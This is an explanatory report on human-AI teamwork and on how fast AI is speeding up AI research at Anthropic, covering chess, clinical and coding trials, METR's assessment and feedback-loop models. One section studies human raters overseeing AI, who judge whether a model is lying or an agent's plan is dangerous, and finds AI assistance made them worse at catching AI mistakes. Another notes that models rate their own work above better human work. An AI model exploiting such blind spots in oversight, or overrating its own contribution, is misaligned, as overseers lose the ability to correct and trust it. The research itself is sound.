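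In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov as saying that the prize money attracted groups of strong grandmasters, who used several computers at once. But the winners, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), were two amateurs with three computers, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose American ratings were 1685 and 1398. Grandmasters are typically rated about 2500, and a player rated 1685 would expect to score roughly one point in 110 games against one of them.

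Kasparov credited the amateurs with knowing how to make their computers examine the right positions deeply. He concluded that weak players who used their computers well could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used their computers less well. One tournament is weak evidence, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) found something similar by comparing the same players' results in ordinary tournaments and in tournaments that involved chess programs, or "engines". Skill at working with an engine was unrelated to ordinary chess skill, or even negatively related to it.

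The human contribution shrank as chess engines improved. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in February 2026 that for 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, a person checking an engine's moves could beat any person or engine alone, but that this period had ended. It is hard to say exactly when it ended. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that today's best engines are far stronger than Deep Blue. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which leaves little opportunity to show what a person adds.

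A person can go from helping a machine to harming it without getting any worse. Suppose the machine gets a share e of its answers wrong. The person corrects a share c of those mistakes, but also spoils a share f of the right answers. Then

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Take someone who corrects half of the machine's mistakes and spoils one right answer in ten:

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
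|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 points | 7 points | 8 points better |
| 10% | 5 points | 9 points | 4 points worse |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 9.9 points | 9.4 points worse |

This person would help the machine with a 1% error rate only if they spoiled fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers. The task is probably even harder, because the mistakes a very good machine still makes are likely to be hard for people to spot.

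### Experiments with older AI systems

The same pattern appears in many other kinds of work. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare very different tasks.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
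| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the result worse. The average was −0.23, but results varied widely, partly depending on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with.

Two of the tasks show this clearly, because the same researchers ran them with the same interface and with AI systems that were equally accurate:

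| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. On the hotel review task, the AI helped the person more, adding 14 points instead of 9, but the AI alone did better than the two together.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

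The kind of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner. When people had to create something, such as text or an image, the pair did 0.19 standard deviations better, though this could be chance because there were only 34 such results. Creative tasks are easier to divide because they often combine a part that needs insight with a lot of routine work. With a yes-or-no decision, the person and the AI usually both do the whole job and then have to settle their disagreements. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance.

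### Misplaced trust and shared mistakes

People can go wrong by trusting an AI too much or too little. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, has studied people who trusted it too little. In one experiment, which he describes in the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even when the estimate was 95%, and when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Most of the problem was that they acted as if their own information was much more accurate than it was.

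In the other experiment, more than 225 radiologists used an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them at reading chest X-rays. Most would have improved if they had copied its answers, but on average their accuracy didn't change. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Moehring found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. But if both are responding to the same shadow, the AI's answer adds nothing and the probability is still 70%, so a second opinion is most valuable when it comes from someone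 who makes different mistakes.

Moehring's experiments used programs that classify cases, not language models. He suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training AI to focus on evidence that people tend to miss. An AI trained this way might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

People might also learn when to trust an AI if they were told how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro's group. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions without practice, and only ten papers included feedback on whether answers were right. With feedback, pairs did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better partner alone, compared with 0.17 worse without it, but neither figure was clearly different from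 zero.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better partner, while pairs given both did 0.30 better, though the second figure is very uncertain. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people learn which explanations to believe only by seeing results. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Feedback is also slow or missing in much real work, such as business strategy.

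### Pairs in 2026

Most of the earlier experiments predate today's language models, which are far more capable and can discuss their reasoning. Studies from 2026 still give mixed results.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still going on, so nobody could have known the results. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average for guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. The best of three investors with business degrees scored 0.45 and got about 60% of pairs right. The combination of these two rankings scored 0.67, lower than the model's ranking alone.

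Merging two rankings afterwards is a poor substitute for working together, because it gives the investor's bad guesses as much weight as the good ones. An investor who saw the model's reasoning might have changed only the predictions they knew something about. But the evidence from fact-checkers suggests that people often misjudge which predictions those are.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a case in which people did add something. Their 69 participants played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, ordering too much cost money to store, and deliveries sometimes came late or not at all. A standard formula gave a recommendation, and a language model could revise it. Higher scores mean more profit:

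| How the orders were decided | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person giving guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| A person, advised by the model and the formula | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision did about 11% better than the model alone. They were particularly useful when the model failed to detect that an order had been lost. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

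The inventory game favoured people more than the Kickstarter predictions did, because the person and the model were about equally good to start with and players saw the results of each order before placing the next. Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outperformed generalists in simulated cases, so on this evidence a family doctor who could overrule it might well make its diagnoses worse. A stronger model might also detect lost orders without a person's help.

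Participants who only gave the model occasional guidance added nothing. This weakens the case for expecting people to contribute mainly by supervising AI from a distance. However, the game measured only profit, and a supervisor's job is often to prevent disasters.

### Choosing between the person and the machine

Even when people are slightly worse than a machine overall, they may be right where it is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind that somebody overseeing AI has to answer, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. For each question they took the most common answer from three paid raters and compared it with the answer of Anthropic's Sonnet model:

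| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

The people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had given it, would have scored 78.0%. On the questions set aside for testing, perfect routing between people and either model would have scored 78% or 79%, compared with 74.9% for routing between the two models, because the models shared more mistakes with each other than with people.

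Real routers have to choose without knowing the right answer. The simplest approach is to follow whichever side is more confident, but Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and partners. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner.

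Some of the gap between 65.3% and 78.0% may be impossible to close. If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, both would be wrong on a quarter of the questions on average. A perfect router would therefore score 75%, but no real method could reliably beat 50%. Some of the answers that only the people got right were presumably lucky guesses too. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which both sides made many mistakes, so the possible gain would be smaller on tasks where either side is nearly always right.

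Giving the raters AI assistance didn't solve the problem. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. Help from Google's Gemini, which divided each question into smaller ones, had a similar effect. Assistance made people more accurate on questions the AI got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became less useful for catching its mistakes. For example, they recognised fewer of the dangerous plans. The raters were hired through a website for AI raters, and experts in deception or computer security might have resisted bad advice better.

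### Doctors and programmers with AI

Hospitals can't always leave a job to a machine, so they often need to know whether AI makes their doctors better. The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, a program first estimated each scan's risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest ones.

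Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The share missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, and false alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. Both improvements probably came in part from the program showing radiologists where to look.

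Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better sign of benefit. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. We also can't tell from the trial whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because a radiologist read every scan.

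Results for software developers are more mixed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

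The trial was small, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The tasks may also have been unusually hard for AI to speed up. The average project had more than a million lines of code and strict standards, and its developers had worked on it for five years, so they already knew where to find things in the code.

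Models improved quickly, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results for both trials:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

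Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. When developers leave out tasks like these, the trial misses the biggest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

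*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to make much quicker. This fits METR's explanation, though the tasks developers held back might have shown a larger effect.

Agents made it hard to measure how long a task takes. If an agent works for three hours and a developer spends half an hour directing it and the rest on another project, the task takes three hours by the clock but only half an hour of the developer's attention. Developers told METR that they had trouble reporting their time for this reason. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

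METR has since run a pilot in which everyone had the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which reports the November pilot, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. People working with AI thus did better with the more capable model, but the comparison doesn't measure how much either group gained from using AI at all.

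It also can't show what the people contributed. The Decoder describes a hypothetical curve that METR drew to illustrate how people who choose well when to use AI could do better than people alone or AI alone. METR warned that its own earlier work gives reasons for doubt.

### Learning from the machine

A person who does better work with AI may be no better at the work without it. But a machine that no longer needs a human partner can still help a person improve, as chess computers have. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the fact that chess computers spread to different places at different times, and found that the computers helped players improve, mainly by replacing human training partners who were hard to find. The computers didn't make typically human mistakes, though, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

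Three randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results:

| Trial | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor, led by a teacher | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | An AI tutor built into courses | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

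Google DeepMind reported the first trial in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, which Google equates to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor could widen differences between students. Google was testing its own product. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* (August 2026) that students seldom used the AI tutor.

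*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at the American university. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take an average student to about the 36th percentile. Grades don't measure ability directly, but a drop this large is reason to doubt that access to a good tutor is harmless. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, which may have kept students working on the problems themselves.

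An earlier experiment supports that explanation. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave AI to some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where neither group had it. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice, but only about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

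Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the drop appeared within months and the doctors were highly experienced.

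One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This may reflect only a preference, since people who take taxis can still walk. Losing a skill hardly matters if the machine is always available and reliable, but it matters a great deal if the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine is wrong 20% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but spoils one right answer in ten. By the formula for chess players and their engines, the reviewer raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. If the reviewer then caught a fifth fewer mistakes, about the size of the drop among the Polish doctors, the benefit would disappear.

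## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Many published figures on recursive self-improvement describe how much of the work AI does, which is different from how much faster AI improves.

If a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting the results, AI could take over all the coding without leading any of the research, because the researcher would still decide what the code was for. AI could then lead many small projects without making the researcher any faster, if nobody would otherwise have done them. Even if the researcher worked ten times as fast, AI might not improve ten times as fast, because the researcher might have to wait for chips to run experiments on.

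For Anthropic, there are estimates of all four quantities:

| Quantity | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% in September |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% in August |
| Speed-up of researchers | Roughly 2 to 10 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress | About 2 times |

### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) takes the latest figure from a securities filing.

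The typical engineer also added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code does jobs that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

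The share of research that AI leads comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
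3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

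A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be explained by the method alone, but the exact figure is less certain because Claude was judging its own contribution. Epoch AI found that models tend to rate their own work above better work by people. A quarter of the work may also provide much less than a quarter of the value, since people have good reason to keep the most important decisions for themselves.

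### How much faster the researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speed-up would mean that the company got as much done with AI as it would without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The author thought such a speed-up very unlikely. In METR's first developer trial, people believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

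Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code instead. In his simplest model,

researcher speed-up = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. With 8 times the code and half their time spent coding, the speed-up is √8, or about 2.8.

This estimate exceeds the twofold limit that Amdahl's law sets when half the work stays at human speed, because Kwa infers that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The limit assumes that researchers always need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code, but they wrote eight times as much.

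How well it does so is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa found that σ hardly affects the answer when M is 8, but this is a mathematical coincidence, and it disappears if one puts the third-quarter figure into the same model:

| σ between code and other work | Researcher speed-up with 8 times the code | With 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
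| 2 (good substitutes) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

So the newer and more dramatic figure says much less about how fast researchers work.

The model also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers' code was roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers might also write code because it has become fun. His central estimate is higher, at about 2.5.

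Kwa estimates the effect of faster researchers on the pace of research with a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which researchers count for 55% of the input and computing power for 45%. If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as fast make research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), even though the amount of code has grown eightfold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

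The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

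Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Outsiders who see only public releases can miss models that are already being used to build their successors. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude without charge for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

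METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
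| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 years' worth to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

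METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If Anthropic's past progress was faster than it looks, the recent acceleration is less than 1.9 times.

The choice of index could also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. Programming is more relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research, but progress in programming may not be typical of AI's other abilities. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

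Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes for the remaining 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

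METR also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

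The public therefore has to rely on the index, which is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and on METR's statement that the hidden evidence points to about double. METR has some reason to be cautious, because it needs the company's cooperation and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access. But it did criticise them, and it was free to report its main conclusions.

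Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but its public statement sounded lower. In August the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2, and the company considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that report's indicators.

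A doubling of the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

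Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, also worked backwards from the doubling to the speed of the researchers:

1. AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, researchers have to be 2² to 3² times as fast, or 4 to 9 times.
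3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up may need to be about 10.

Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12. However, the squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to the starting point. Using 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, instead of 2 to 3 in the first step would give a speed-up of only about 2. Self-reports are weak evidence here because they have been badly wrong before.

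### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of its own improvement, progress might not keep speeding up without more human researchers and computing power, both of which have been growing quickly. According to a calculation Cunningham and colleagues published in September, AI was not yet useful enough to keep progress speeding up without that growth.

Their model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If 1% more research produces 0.5% more discoveries, for example, the elasticity is 0.5. To find the strength of a feedback loop, one multiplies the elasticities around it:

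loop strength = r × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

Here r is the return to research effort from the growth model. Acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. From Epoch's data, they estimated that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to make research about three times as productive, a gain of about 15% per point.

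The actual gain seemed to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI made them four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, as Anthropic's staff reported, then each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At that rate, tripling efficiency would make research only 1.9 times as productive.

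The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes only people, who are one of several inputs to research. But the 9% is an average over the whole period. Most of the growth in code at Anthropic came late, from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the middle of 2026, so the latest points may have been worth much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

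### Why Naam gets a larger shortfall

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites the same model, but with Cunningham and colleagues' figures the loop strength is about 0.56, so it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

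Changing a few of the inputs is enough to produce either Naam's answer or the opposite one:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Speed-up of researchers over the 16 points | Researchers' share of research input | Loop strength | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 times | 100% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 3-fold | 4 times | 55% | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 3-fold | 2 times | 55% | 0.15 | 6.5 times |
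| 6-fold | 4 times | 100% | 0.92 | 1.1 times |
| 10-fold | 4 times | 100% | 1.18 | None |

The third row falls within Naam's range. It assumes that staff overestimated their speed-up by a factor of two, and that computing power supplies 45% of the research input, as in Greenblatt's rule. Both assumptions are reasonable, but so are estimates of efficiency growth above the threefold figure, which covers only the first main stage of training. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold growth in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole of development.

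All five rows assume that research effort grows threefold a year, which may now be too low. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than before, r is smaller and the loop is weaker. The disagreement is therefore mostly about quantities that AI companies could measure but outsiders have to guess.

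### Algorithms and computing power

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high.

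Outsiders usually estimate progress in algorithms by subtracting the effect of computing power from the total improvement. If they overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used, they underestimated progress in algorithms. Efficiency may then have grown more than threefold a year, which would make the loop stronger.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need little computing power to train its final model, but only after using far more on experiments to learn how. In 2024, for example, final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Kaplan's statement thus supports both the idea of faster growth in efficiency and the idea that a chip shortage would hold back even very fast researchers.

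### Narrow and broad capability

AI could also speed up its own development without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own development. AI might therefore advance very quickly in programming, mathematics and other work with answers that a computer can check, but slowly in management or teaching.

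METR's assessment measured well-specified tasks, so it is mainly evidence about narrow capabilities. Narrow progress could still lead to broader capabilities, for instance if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

Even narrow acceleration might be brief if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the other parts would limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

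### Whether AI can judge research

AI is already very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. AI might fail to improve other parts of research, such as choosing what to work on.

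Claude has also designed its own experiments. One project aimed to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

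Tests of judgment itself give less consistent results. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher did. It preferred the answers of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the improvement between models is more informative than their lead over people.

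*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill shouldn't have affected the result. Opus was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt at each task. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

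This suggests a way round the shortage of chips. If AI gets the same information from fewer than half as many experiments, the same chips can support more than twice as much research. Researchers and computing power would then be better substitutes for each other than Cotra's calculation assumes.

AI did much worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which tests how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would reach 60% about 3% of the time, so even the best model may have had little real skill. Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

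The two tests' results may differ so much because a model in TasteVal can learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a model in TASTE has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Expert opinion is also a less certain standard than an experimental result, since experts may be wrong about which proposal is better. But if AI is poor at judging untested ideas, companies will have to keep relying on people to choose projects or use computing power to test more bad ideas.
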